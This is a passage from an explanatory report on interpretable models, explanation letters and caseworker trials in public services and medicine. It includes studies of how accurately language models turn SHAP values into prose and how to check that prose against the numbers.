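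The models estimate p, the probability that a patient among the first 100 in the sequence accepts the kidney. The researchers gave a cost of 1 to keeping a kidney in sequence when none of them would accept it, and a cost of β to moving one that someone would have accepted. The expected costs are therefore 1 − p for keeping it and βp for moving it. They are equal when

p = 1 / (1 + β)

With β = 0.5, the system recommends moving a kidney if p is below two-thirds. It uses a decision tree and 80 rules taken from a random forest, and gives each rule a 99% confidence interval. A rule counts only if its whole interval lies on one side of the threshold. If the tree and the forest rules conflict, or neither is certain enough, the system defers the decision. The study used XGBoost for the deferred decisions, though a person could make them instead.

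On 21,574 test kidneys, readable rules decided 93.5% of cases and the system deferred the other 6.5%. The system's accuracy was 0.802, compared with 0.815 for XGBoost alone, and its average cost was 9.1% higher. It also flagged 1,920 of the 2,738 reasonable-quality kidneys that had gone unused, while XGBoost flagged 2,079. The difference of 159 is too large to ignore, even though flagging a kidney doesn't guarantee a transplant, which also requires a suitable patient.

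Most of the extra loss of accuracy came from a small group of kidneys. For the 79% of kidneys on which the tree and the forest rules were both certain and agreed, the rules were nearly as accurate as XGBoost (0.849 against 0.853). For the 14% on which only one of them was certain, the rules did much worse than XGBoost. Sending those kidneys to XGBoost as well would have raised the system's accuracy to about 0.812, and readable rules would still have decided nearly four in five cases.

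Readable rules also let people question past practice. Pollack and colleagues had a language-model agent compare 113 rules with medical research. It recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of those eight concern acute kidney injury, which recent studies suggest need not shorten a transplant's life. A model would score higher on an accuracy test by repeating the old refusals. Doctors have yet to review the agent's recommendations, but they could read 113 rules far more easily than 21,574 cases. One published rule applies only to kidneys recovered up to 2019, so readers can see that it will never apply to a new one. A similar dependence on the year could easily go unnoticed in an XGBoost model.

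Mixed systems create a new kind of inequality when they sort people, because some groups may get readable decisions more often than others. In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) measured this inequality as the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest shares of readable decisions. If rules settle the cases of 80% of native-born registrants and 50% of those born abroad, the gap is 30 percentage points. If a tenth of registrants were born abroad, the overall share would be 77%, which would hide the gap.

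The researchers tested four methods on data about criminal defendants, incomes and employment, retraining each method 1,000 times at each of ten settings. In several cases the rules covered nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in another, a gap approaching 100 percentage points. With one method, African-American defendants generally received fewer readable decisions than other groups. Gaps tended to be largest when rules settled between a quarter and three-quarters of cases. In that range, many individuals also received a readable decision from one model but not from another about equally accurate model.

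Limiting the gap to 5 points during training greatly reduced it on new cases, with little effect on accuracy. The limit did not make the sorting of individuals less arbitrary. An agency that uses a mixed system should set such a limit and publish each group's share of readable decisions. It should also consider giving the hard cases to experienced caseworkers. XGBoost was wrong about 30% of the deferred kidneys, compared with 15% of those on which both sets of rules agreed, so the people who get the least readable decisions may also face the most errors.

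### Welfare, health and hiring

A black box is a poor choice for deciding whether to stop someone's benefits. Claimants often know facts that are missing from the file, and they need to know the reasons for a decision to see which of those facts matter. The agency may never learn that it wrongly refused someone who did not appeal. When Indiana automated its welfare eligibility process, claimants received notices that cited a "failure to cooperate". Vredenburgh quotes a state senator's complaint that they no longer had a caseworker to call about a missing document or signature. A black box might be acceptable for deciding whom to offer extra help with forms, because a wrong score would harm claimants much less.

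A black box is much easier to justify for detecting disease in X-rays. It can be far more accurate than a readable model on images, radiologists can examine the same picture, and further tests often show within weeks whether the model was right. Validation still has to cover different hospitals. Rudin describes a neural network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, which identified the equipment rather than the disease. She argues that an interpretable model, or even an explanation, would have exposed the problem. A trial at a hospital with other equipment could also expose it, and would measure how much accuracy the model loses there.

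Hiring models are hard to validate because employers never see how rejected applicants would have performed. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill service jobs he was qualified for. He had to take a personality test for each one, and every employer rejected him. He found out that he had scored "red", the lowest result, only because a friend told him. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint, which few applicants could have done with so little information.

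Vredenburgh would require less explanation for one job application than for a welfare decision, since an applicant can usually try elsewhere. That reasoning fails if many employers use the same test. American regulators look for discrimination by comparing groups' hiring rates, and treat a rate that is 80% or less of the highest group's as a warning sign. This check can reveal a bias against women, but seldom one against people with bipolar disorder, because employers rarely know who has it. An employer that can neither measure the gain from a black box nor detect whom it harms should use a short, readable test of skills the job requires.

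## Writing explanations that caseworkers and affected people can use

Someone has to put the result into words, whether an agency chooses a readable model or a black box. An EBM's table of log-odds contributions explains the result faithfully, but few claimants could use it to decide whether to appeal. Research on how people explain decisions to each other is a better guide to what a letter or a caseworker's screen should contain.

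### How people explain decisions

In 2019 the computer scientist Tim Miller surveyed what the social sciences had found out about explanations. *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a linguistic analysis of letters to Swedish jobseekers, summarises his criteria. A good explanation is:

- contrastive: it explains why one thing happened instead of another. Ana wants to know why the job centre sent her to an outside organisation instead of offering her one of its own courses.
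- selective: it gives the few points that matter most.
- causal: it gives causes, not just statistics.
- social: it is part of a conversation, so the listener can ask about whatever is still unclear.

Predictive models make the causal criterion hard to meet, because an agency can explain what caused a score but rarely what caused a person's unemployment. The agency can therefore safely write "Your 14 months out of work raised the estimate", but not "You will struggle to find work because of your 14 months out of work".

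People also leave parts of their explanations unsaid. A doctor who recommends a flu vaccination to an 80-year-old "due to your age" need not add that flu is more dangerous for old people, or that 80 is old. Berman (2026), in *What do you base that conclusion on?*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Gothenburg, found this throughout transcripts of medical conversations. Doctors often gave each other exact figures. For example, one justified another dose of a painkiller during an operation by mentioning a blood pressure of 177, which a colleague would know was high.

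Doctors used vaguer words with patients, but chose words that showed how to interpret the fact. One patient heard that his blood oxygen was "a bit lower than one would expect", asked for the number, and learned that it was 93% when at least 95% would be normal. Someone reading a letter can't immediately ask a follow-up question, so the letter should give both the number and its interpretation.

Speakers also state general rules and let the listener apply them. When a patient asked about a lung transplant, the doctor answered that transplants are not feasible for lung cancer, without repeating that the patient had the disease.

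An explanation can leave out a premise when both people know it, but a jobseeker may not know any of the premises behind a model's assessment. Suppose a letter tells a 45-year-old who has been unemployed for a year that age and unemployment contributed to a middling assessment. Each fact might have suggested a middling result, or one might have raised the assessment and the other lowered it. The jobseeker may guess wrong and still think the letter was clear.

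The type of model affects how safe such shortcuts are. Readers told that a patient's "relatively mild back pain" raised the predicted chance of a good result will infer that milder pain always raises it. Berman proves that this inference is correct for logistic regression and similar models, in which each feature has a single weight. It can be wrong for non-linear models, including readable ones. In Räz's Swiss EBM, for example, risk rose, fell and rose again as insured income increased. "Your relatively high income raised your risk" would mislead most readers, so the explanation should also state the range of incomes for which this is true.

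People can misread even a simple model when they explain it in their own words. Berman and Howes (2026), in *Informing Design and Research Concerning Conversationally Explainable AI Systems*, paired volunteers for 35 online chats. One person in each pair saw charts of how a logistic regression with two to five features had estimated the other's personality from their taste in music. Explanations of the estimates came up in 13 chats and mostly matched the charts. However, one volunteer told a partner that a low score for openness came from not liking loud, high-energy music, but the charts showed the opposite. The partner had doubts but replied "ok, I see". Another volunteer cited a dislike of death metal, which was not a feature of the model. Caseworkers improvising from a chart may make the same mistakes, so an agency should give them tested sentences.

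### A letter its reader can contest

A decision letter from the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, which *Too Far Away from the Job Market* quotes in translation, is a good model, although no predictive model was involved. The agency was reducing someone's sickness benefit, and its reasoning had four steps:

1. Half compensation requires that a person's capacity for work has fallen by at least half.
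2. The recipient has worked 24 hours a week since January.
3. Working more than half-time for over three months shows that the recipient's capacity has improved significantly.
4. The recipient can therefore receive no more than a quarter of full compensation.

The recipient can dispute the fact by showing that the agency's record of the hours is wrong. They can also dispute the interpretation, for example with medical evidence that their capacity has not improved. And they can infer that the agency would not have drawn this conclusion if they had worked half-time or less. The letter could make this clearer by stating how many hours count as half-time. With a 40-hour week the limit would be 20, so the recipient was 4 hours over it.

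A letter that only names the factors, as the Swedish employment service's letters about job support do, gives the reader none of these openings. When a model contributed to the decision, the writer should:

1. Name the decision and who made it. Say what the model computed and what the official decided.
2. State the person's own facts with their values: "14 months out of work in the past five years", not "unemployment history".
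3. Say which way each fact pushed the score. If two facts mattered only in combination, say that.
4. Give the distance to the threshold, and say that the agency set it. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* suggests wording such as a need for support of 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, with the programme recommended from 3 to 7.
5. Say what is uncertain, in numbers of people where possible.
6. Say what the person can correct or appeal, to whom and by when.

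### Features people can read

Stating the facts helps only if readers understand them. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) spent a year working with 19 social workers in Colorado who decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. They work in teams that spend five to ten minutes on a case. The teams were about to get a linear model that used 461 features to score, from 1 to 20, the likelihood that the child would be removed from home within two years. In a trial session, one team said it did not know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately.

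The researchers built a tool called Sibyl that lists each feature's SHAP contribution to the score. Most of the improvements they made after talking to the social workers concerned wording:

| What confused the social workers | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Entries such as "child has siblings: False" | Only true statements: "child does not have siblings" |
| "Positive" contributions, which raise the risk and are therefore bad news | "Risk factors" and "protective factors", the terms the social workers already used |
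| A list of more than 400 factors | Ten factors, with the rest available on request |
| A child's age as a number and again as several yes-or-no age bands | One factor for age, with the contributions added up |

Rewording will not make every feature believable. The tool listed two parents' missing dates of birth as a strong protective factor, which one social worker could not believe. If the list is accurate, the model lowered the score because those dates were missing. Analysts then have to find out why, and remove the feature if nobody can justify using it.

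*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of the confusion and distrust in this project came from the features, not from the model or the type of explanation. The model was linear and people had chosen its features by hand, so those two properties are not enough to make a score understandable. The paper advises analysts to convert features back into a form people use before showing them. If the software has rescaled Ana's 14 months to 0.4, for example, the screen should still say 14 months. It should also mark any value the software filled in because the real one was missing.

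### What users ask for

Bauer, Mühlbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Integration in Public Sector AI*, interviewed caseworkers at the German employment service about a prototype that recommends jobs. The caseworkers wanted to know where the suggestions came from, and would be more likely to accept the system if they knew how it handled potentially discriminatory factors. They also wanted the agency to tell jobseekers that the suggestions were not binding, since jobseekers might otherwise take them as orders or ignore them. In a related experiment with hypothetical systems for choosing training courses, caseworkers strongly preferred ones that gave understandable, non-binding advice and clearly saved time, which a long explanation would use up.

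Jobseekers mainly want to understand what a system produces and to get information they can act on, according to a 2022 study by Scott and colleagues that *Too Far Away from the Job Market* summarises. Even if the model's output cannot show them how to find work, a letter can suggest a step they can take, such as checking a date, sending in a certificate or calling a named official.

Caseworkers do not always use the explanations they ask for. The social workers in Colorado had been interested in seeing how a score would change if the facts were different. Thirteen of them then tested Sibyl in 73 case analyses using synthetic data. They rated the list of factors helpful in 67 analyses and the what-if screen helpful in 12. Nobody chose the screen that ranked factors by their overall importance to the model. The study collected these ratings but did not measure whether the tool improved decisions.

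### Explaining predictions about spinal surgery

Swedish spine clinics use a tool in consultations of about 20 minutes to predict the results of an operation. It estimates the length of the hospital stay and the patient's chances of being satisfied and of having much less pain a year later. The models are logistic regressions and similar models, but the original tool did not explain its predictions for individual patients. Berman and two colleagues designed a version that does, first published in 2025.

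The new screen compares the patient with an average patient with the same diagnosis. In one example, the patient has a 70% chance of a successful result, compared with 61% for the average patient. Below this, the screen lists up to three factors that raise the chance and three that lower it, ordered by the size of their effect, such as "relatively short duration of leg pain" or "has other illnesses". Another panel gives the model's general rules and their largest possible effect. For spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal, lower disability can raise the calculated chance of success by up to 33 percentage points.

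Four surgeons tried the prototype. One wrote how he would explain a 76% chance of being satisfied to a patient. He would say that this was 10% worse than average, partly because of long-lasting back pain and other illnesses. His explanation matched the model. Two others did not know how to explain that the predictions came from past patients, so Berman added a note about the data. The screen showed that the model treated the effect of age as a straight line, which allowed one surgeon to question that assumption. In the data, satisfaction followed a slight curve, with a peak at around 35 years.

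Four people are too few to show that surgeons in general will understand the screen. A clear list of reasons can also make a weak prediction look strong. The models' AUCs for satisfaction and pain were only 0.62 to 0.69, and a patient who hears three sensible reasons for a 70% chance would not suspect this unless the surgeon mentioned it.

### What-if tools

A what-if tool lets the user change entries in a file, then reruns the model and shows the new score. Sibyl's version let users change up to four factors at once and listed the score that would result from reversing each yes-or-no factor.

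The screen let users change one entry without changing others that depend on it, such as a child's age without the age band. The model then scored a combination of entries that no real child could have. The social workers also worried that people would read the results as advice or as evidence of causes. They thought the screen would be more useful to supervisors who review decisions afterwards.

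*Too Far Away from the Job Market* recommends tools that let jobseekers ask questions such as "What if I move to Stockholm?" The answer would not show whether moving helps, so it is safer to use these tools to check for errors, such as a wrong qualification in Ben's file. When someone changes one entry, the tool should automatically update any entries linked to it. It should also state next to every result that the result shows a change in the score, not in the person's chances.

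### Language models as writers

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested how well five large language models turn SHAP values into prose. They used 400 people's cases from data on credit, employment, school and law school, in which a random forest had predicted a bad outcome. The prompt asked for an explanation addressed to the person, and it described the data and the meaning of SHAP values. It also gave the person's facts alongside typical values for people with a favourable result, the predicted probability and threshold, and the three features with the largest contributions.

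The researchers checked whether each text gave the right values for the features, the right direction of their effects and the right order of importance:

| Language model | Values correct | Directions correct | Order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
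| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

Newer models may do better, but even small error rates add up across the features in a letter. With three features per letter, a 1.4% error rate for directions means that up to 4 letters in 100 contain a wrong direction, compared with at least 29 in 100 for GPT-4o mini.

Most wrong directions were what the researchers call plausible falsehoods. In 86% of them, the text presented a fact that had helped the person as a reason for the bad result. In the employment data, one to five years of experience always lowered the predicted risk that an employee would leave. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, following the assumption that more experience means more stability. Readers are unlikely to notice these errors because they sound right.

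The errors also affected women more than men. GPT-4o mini gave only 37% of women the right direction for the most important feature, compared with 70% of men, because twice as many women as men had one to five years of experience. Hiding the employee's sex from the language model would not solve this, because the length of experience triggered the error.

Naming the group did cause other differences. In 38% of its letters to non-white law school applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added that race and gender had played no role, compared with 12% of its letters to white applicants. An agency should therefore leave protected characteristics out of the prompt and also compare error rates between groups.

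For a third of the students, all three features listed in the prompt had lowered the predicted risk of failing. These students still had a bad result because the threshold was only 10%. With no listed feature to explain the result, two of the language models presented good facts as bad ones, and told students who had never failed a class about past "challenges". The prompt should include the features that pushed towards the decision, or explain that the threshold is low.

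### Checking the text against the numbers

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) automates the checking. One language model reads the finished text and records the value, direction and rank the text gives for each feature. A simple program compares this record with the SHAP table and reports any mismatch, and then a language model rewrites the text. Of the 100 initial texts, written by an older model, 30 contained errors. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the extraction and rewriting, 6 still contained errors after one revision and 3 after two.

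Adding instructions on how to fix each error did not help, and 8 or 9 texts were still wrong. When another component also suggested smoother wording, the order of importance became less accurate on four of the five data sets. An agency should therefore run the check after all editing.

The extraction step is fairly reliable. In *How good is my story?* (2024), it caught every text the researchers had deliberately corrupted and wrongly flagged 1 of 53 correct ones. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a second language model to grade each text for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. A grade is harder to audit than a list of mismatches, but it can also cover style.

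Coverage is a weaker test than accuracy. The clinical summaries in *NEURON* (2026) mentioned factors that carried about 94% of total SHAP weight, but a summary can mention a factor and still get its direction wrong. He and Martens's check accepts a text that gives no value for a feature, but in official letters a missing value should count as an error.

All these checks depend on the agency having already tested the SHAP figures themselves. If a text still fails after two revisions, the software should replace it with a fixed template. For routine letters, a template may be better from the start, since it cannot reverse the direction of an effect unless someone wrote it that way.

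### One case, two explanations

The job centre's black box gives Ana a 60% risk of long-term unemployment, and the centre sends people with 35% or more to an outside organisation. Suppose that more than 12 months out of work counts as long, and fewer than 10 vacancies per 100 jobseekers as a weak job market. The caseworker has not yet heard about Ana's job offer. Before the meeting, the screen could show this:

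> The model recommends referring Ana to an outside organisation, but you make the decision. It estimates a 60% risk that she will be out of work for more than a year, above the centre's threshold of 35%. Last year, 58 of every 100 people with this score were out of work that long. Her score is above the threshold because she was out of work for 14 months of the past five years, which is long, and her district has a weak job market, with 6 vacancies per 100 jobseekers. Either factor alone would leave her below the threshold. She would score 20% with 12 months or less out of work, and 30% with a stronger job market. The model uses no other facts, so it leaves out job offers, qualifications and health. It already includes her past unemployment, so weighing that again would count it twice. Ask Ana whether the 14 months are right, whether they include parental leave, and whether she has any job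 prospects. Record your reasons, whether or not you follow the recommendation.

Suppose that the caseworker forgets to ask about job prospects and follows the recommendation. The letter to Ana could read:

> Dear Ana,
>
> I have decided to refer you to an outside organisation instead of offering you a course at the job centre. I followed the recommendation of a computer model, because nothing I learned at our meeting gave me a reason not to.
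>
> The model estimates a 60% risk that you will be out of work for more than a year. Out of 100 people with this estimate, about 60 are out of work that long and about 40 find a job sooner. We cannot tell which group you will be in. Our managers have decided that we normally refer people with an estimate of 35% or more.
>
> Two facts together put you above 35%. According to our records, you were out of work for 14 months in the past five years, which we count as long. Your district also has only 6 vacancies for every 100 jobseekers. If you had been out of work for 12 months or less, your estimate would have been 20%, and the model would not have recommended a referral.
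>
> Please check that 14 months is correct. Parental leave does not count as time out of work. If the number is wrong, or if you have a job offer or other news, call me by 18 December and I will look at the decision again.
>
> You can also appeal by 8 January, using the enclosed form. An official who had no part in this decision will review it.

The letter leaves out the 30% that Ana would have scored in a stronger job market, because she might take it as advice to move. The caseworker can see that figure and explain it if Ana asks. All the numbers about Ana come from her file or from runs of the black box, so a template can fill them in. The caseworker has to write the sentence about the meeting, because no software can check whether it is true.

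## Testing explanations with caseworkers and clinicians

The screen for Ana's caseworker could be accurate and easy to read and still lead to worse decisions. A caseworker might dwell on one listed fact and overlook the rest of the file, or follow a wrong recommendation because the reasons sound sensible. To find out whether this happens, an agency has to compare the decisions staff make when they see the explanation with those they make when they don't.

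### A trial with three groups

A full trial randomly assigns staff or cases to three groups: no score, the score alone, and the score with an explanation. Comparing the first two groups shows whether the model helps, and comparing the last two shows whether the explanation adds anything.

The trial should measure real outcomes, because staff can agree with a model that is wrong. At the job centre, this means waiting a year to see who is still out of work. Even then, the decision may have changed the outcome. If the centre supports Ana and she finds a job, nobody can tell whether the prediction was wrong or the support worked. Comparing employment rates between randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, because random assignment makes the groups alike at the start.

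Analysts also need to count good and bad overrides separately. Suppose two groups of caseworkers each decide 200 cases, and the model's recommendation is right in 140 of them:

| | Score alone | Score with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations that caseworkers override | 20 of 140 | 5 of 140 |
| Wrong recommendations that caseworkers override | 30 of 60 | 15 of 60 |
| Correct final decisions | 150 | 150 |
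| Recommendations followed | 75% | 90% |

The caseworkers who see explanations follow the model more often, and would probably report more trust in it, but their decisions are no more accurate and they catch only half as many of the model's mistakes. A survey of trust would make the explanation look like a success, and measuring accuracy alone would not show that caseworkers catch fewer mistakes.

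Such a trial has to be large. Suppose 70% of decisions are correct with the score alone, and the job centre wants a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise to 75%. If all cases were independent, each group would need about 1,250. But one caseworker decides many cases, and some caseworkers are better than others, so the number has to grow by the factor

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of cases per caseworker, and ρ measures how similar the results are among one caseworker's cases. If each caseworker has 50 cases and ρ is 0.02, the factor is about 2. Each group then needs about 2,500 cases and 50 caseworkers, which is more caseworkers than a single job centre is likely to employ.

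### The employment service experiment

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a public employment service in the European Union tested SHAP on working counsellors from October 2019 to June 2020. Counsellors there must rate every new registrant's risk of being out of work for a year or more. Boosted trees gave them a score and a rating of low, medium or high, and they could keep or replace the rating. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

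The researchers randomly assigned six job centres to two groups of three. In one group, 77 counsellors saw only a score and a rating. In the other, 79 counsellors also saw six features chosen by SHAP, a method that divides a score among the features. When the rating was high, these were the six features that had raised the risk most. Because both groups saw the score, the experiment tests the effect of the explanation, not of the model.

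Wan and colleagues suspected that an explanation does harm when it contradicts what counsellors believe. To find such contradictions, they ran two regressions on data from the centres without SHAP. They used one to find which features were associated with a high rating from the model, and the other to find which were associated with counsellors lowering or raising the rating. The model and the counsellors clearly conflicted on only one feature, a college degree. The model tended to rate graduates as higher risk, while counsellors tended to lower graduates' ratings.

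The main analysis covers 5,728 cases that the model rated high. It fits this equation:

accuracy = γ₀ + γ₁ × SHAP + γ₂ × degree + γ₃ × SHAP × degree + γ₄ × risk score + quarter of the year

Accuracy is 1 if the counsellor's final rating matched what happened, according to data from December 2021. SHAP is 1 in the centres that showed explanations. Degree is 1 if a college degree was among the six features, or would have been if the centre had shown them. The results, in percentage points, were:

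| Term | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, when the list does not include a degree | −3.5 | 1.5 |
| Degree, in centres without SHAP | +3.1 | 2.3 |
| Extra effect of SHAP when the list includes a degree | −10.4 | 3.0 |

Decisions were therefore 3.5 points less accurate with an explanation than without one. If the explanation named a degree, they were a further 10.4 points less accurate, for a total loss of 13.9 points.

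A further regression separates the ratings that counsellors kept from those they changed. For cases with a degree on the list, its terms add up to accuracy about 7 points lower in the SHAP centres when counsellors kept the high rating, and about 19 points lower when they changed it. Those who kept it were also about 0.17 points more confident on the five-point scale, although they were right less often. These figures are harder to interpret than the main result because counsellors chose whether to change a rating after seeing the explanation, so the cases they changed in the two sets of centres may not be comparable.

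The small number of centres is a serious weakness, because three centres can be chosen from six in only 20 ways. Even if all three SHAP centres had done worse than the other three, a split that extreme, in either direction, would arise by chance one time in ten. The same limit applies to the gap between graduates and other jobseekers in each centre. The published standard errors are much smaller because they are based on thousands of cases rather than six centres, and Wan and colleagues report no correction for similarity between cases from the same centre.

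Local job markets could also have produced the result. A counsellor who keeps a high rating is right only if the person stays out of work. If graduates near the three SHAP centres found jobs more easily than those elsewhere, high ratings for them would have been wrong more often, whatever the screen showed. The equation adjusts for the risk score and the quarter but not for the centre. The pandemic began halfway through the study and may have affected the six areas differently.

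The role of belief is also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers inferred what counsellors believed from their overrides and did not ask them. With only one conflicting feature, they could not separate the effect of the conflict from that of anything else unusual about graduates' cases.

The service could have drawn much firmer conclusions by randomising its 156 counsellors individually, though colleagues in one office might then have talked about the explanations and made the two groups more alike. It could also have introduced explanations at each centre on a different, randomly chosen date, and compared each centre with itself before and after. The experiment gives agencies a good reason to test an explanation before relying on it, but the 10-point difference it found is not a dependable estimate of the harm to expect.

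### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Staff who have other information can correct a model without an explanation of its output. Allegheny County's child-welfare tool provided an accidental test when it displayed some wrong scores for a time. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) first studied how hotline workers responded to these scores, and Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) extended the analysis under the same title.

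The workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. The tool scores two risks, that a child will be removed from home and that the child will be reported again, and displays the higher score. If the removal score is 18 or more out of 20, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

The tool changed decisions after its launch in August 2016. Workers investigated 77% of the reports whose scores called for this approval, up from 65%. They investigated 49% of the other reports, down from 61%. The county accepted 17% of investigated families for services, up from 14%.

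The wrong scores arose mainly because database queries returned zeros for some of a family's history. Most displayed scores were still correct or close to it. Families whose displayed scores were too low had about 1.7 times the odds of being investigated as other families with the same correct score, although workers who simply followed the screen would have investigated them less often. Once investigated, these families also had about 2.8 times the odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened. The workers seem to have noticed real risks that the displayed score missed.

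The fault did not affect families at random, so these ratios do not measure how much the workers improved on the tool, but they do show that workers were not just following its number. The evidence is less reassuring for the 41 reports that wrongly required a supervisor's approval. Workers investigated these more often than similar reports, and the investigations led to services less often. With so few cases this could be chance, but an extra step that discouraged workers from closing a report would produce the same pattern.

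Fogliato and colleagues point out that the workers could still hear the allegation and look up the family's correct records. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score might be worse at spotting a wrong one. An explanation that listed the values behind the score might help them, since "no earlier reports" would look odd next to a file that lists five. We can't tell from the Allegheny data whether it would, because they include no comparison between scores with and without explanations.

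Workers' judgement also affected racial disparities. Before the tool's launch, they investigated 68% of reports involving Black children and 59% of reports involving other children. Afterwards they investigated 62% and 53%, so the gap stayed at 9 points. It would have been 15 points if the county had automatically investigated the highest-scoring reports. An earlier version of Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), which also studied the launch, found that racial disparities in child-welfare interventions fell, though its findings on children's welfare were less clear. Vaithianathan led the tool's development, which is a reason to give weight to the separate analysis by Fogliato and colleagues.

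### Child-welfare scores in randomised trials

A Colorado county ran a randomised trial of a similar tool from November 2020 to March 2022. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) covers 4,681 children and compares those in families whose scores the caseworkers could see with those in families whose scores were hidden. The caseworkers knew what the model predicted and what data it used, but received no explanation of individual scores. The outcomes came from statewide hospital records, which neither the model nor the caseworkers controlled.

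Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), so the evidence for an overall effect is barely statistically significant. Several of the separate measures were significant only among children referred in the first year, in an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance.

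The overall share of families that caseworkers investigated did not change, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often, so the improvement did not come from obeying the score. Grimon and Mills analysed notes from team meetings and found that teams with a score paid more attention to family structure and recent changes in a family's circumstances. The improvement was concentrated in complicated cases. One plausible reason is that the score summed up a long history in one number, leaving the team more time for the current allegation. A trial that measured only agreement with the model would have shown no effect.

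Scores rarely changed decisions in Douglas County, also in Colorado. The transcript study by Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues, which found that caseworkers ignored middling scores and explained away disagreement, drew on 41 usable recordings from the county. These covered 207 referrals, and teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each. The researchers found only two referrals in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider unexplained cuts on a child. In the other, a score of 20 prompted a caseworker to alert colleagues who were already investigating the family. Across all the referrals with scores, the researchers detected no association between the score and the decision.

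The recordings also show caseworkers inventing explanations because they were given none. They turned the score into a guessing game, and explained one high score as "probably because of the alcohol". They expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the model did not use them. Some had not read the training material. The screen showed what percentage of children with each score were later removed from home, but the teams discussed only the score itself, a number from 1 to 20. One caseworker said of a score of 12, "I don't know what that means." A correct list of reasons would have settled some of these guesses, but nobody tested whether it would have improved the decisions.

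The two counties may have had such different results partly because their teams saw the score at different stages. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, a team heard the allegation, looked at the score and then discussed the case until everyone agreed. Douglas County told its teams to reach an assessment before opening the score, so by then they had a decision to defend. This comparison is only suggestive, because the counties also differed in staff, caseload and time period, and the recordings cover the first months of a new tool.

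*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports on a randomised trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, in which supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual records. Foster placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. There was no sign that racial disparities widened.

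*Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper, argues instead that child-welfare workers under time pressure default to the algorithm. It uses national data from 2010 to 2023 to compare agencies before and after they adopted such tools. The number of investigations did not rise, but the share that confirmed maltreatment fell substantially. This could be because workers stopped thinking for themselves, or because agencies changed their standards of proof at the same time. The Douglas County recordings show workers doing nearly the opposite of defaulting to the algorithm, but they cover only one county.

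### Overrides in the Swedish employment service

The largest body of evidence on whether caseworkers' overrides help jobseekers comes from Sweden's employment service. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) analysed 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made in 2022. An algorithm recommended that each jobseeker either join a support programme or search alone. Caseworkers saw the recommendation but not the score behind it. They could override it within limits set by the agency, and did so in 13.5% of cases. Jobseekers booked a time slot and could not choose their caseworker, so each caseworker dealt with a similar mix of people.

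Rambjer first looked at the jobseekers whom caseworkers left to search alone. If caseworkers are good at finding the people who need support, those they leave alone should find work easily. Full-time employment within six months among these jobseekers was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if caseworkers had used the algorithm's ranking to choose the same number of people. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm by this measure, although 71% did better than random selection.

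Among all jobseekers, too, full-time employment within six months was about 1.4 percentage points lower at the average rate of overrides than if caseworkers had followed every recommendation. After 12 months the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. People on a training course have less time to look for work, and the benefits of training may take more than a year to appear. The comparisons rely on estimates of what would have happened if caseworkers had always followed the algorithm, because none did.

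Overrides varied a great deal in quality. Caseworkers had to record a reason when they rejected a recommendation for job-search assistance. For those who were then left to search alone, Rambjer compared the share who found full-time work with the 55.6% expected of jobseekers chosen at random:

| Reason for the override | Cases | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The person has some work or will start a job soon | 1,164 | +23.5 |
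| The caseworker expects a quick return to work | 502 | +6.8 |
| Another organisation is already helping | 295 | −16.5 |
| The person declines the support | 195 | −32.0 |

In Sweden, overrides based on facts like Ana's job offer were good ones. Those based on caseworkers' general impressions also seem to have had some value, though most of the jobseekers involved had been unemployed for at least six months and may not be comparable with the average jobseeker. The people who declined support did badly on their own. An agency that counted all four kinds of override together would learn little about when to encourage them.

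The overrides also made access to programmes more equal. The algorithm recommended support for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of people born in Sweden, a larger gap than Rambjer's estimate of their job prospects justified. Caseworkers assigned it to 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of the Swedish-born. But as overrides increased, employment fell among the Swedish-born and did not measurably change among immigrants. Whether the overrides were worthwhile therefore depends partly on how much the agency values equal access.

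Caseworkers saw no explanations, so the study cannot show whether explanations would have improved their overrides. Its findings suggest that future trials should judge explanations by whether they increase overrides based on facts the model lacks, such as a job offer, and reduce those that lead to worse results.

### Clinicians and biased diagnoses

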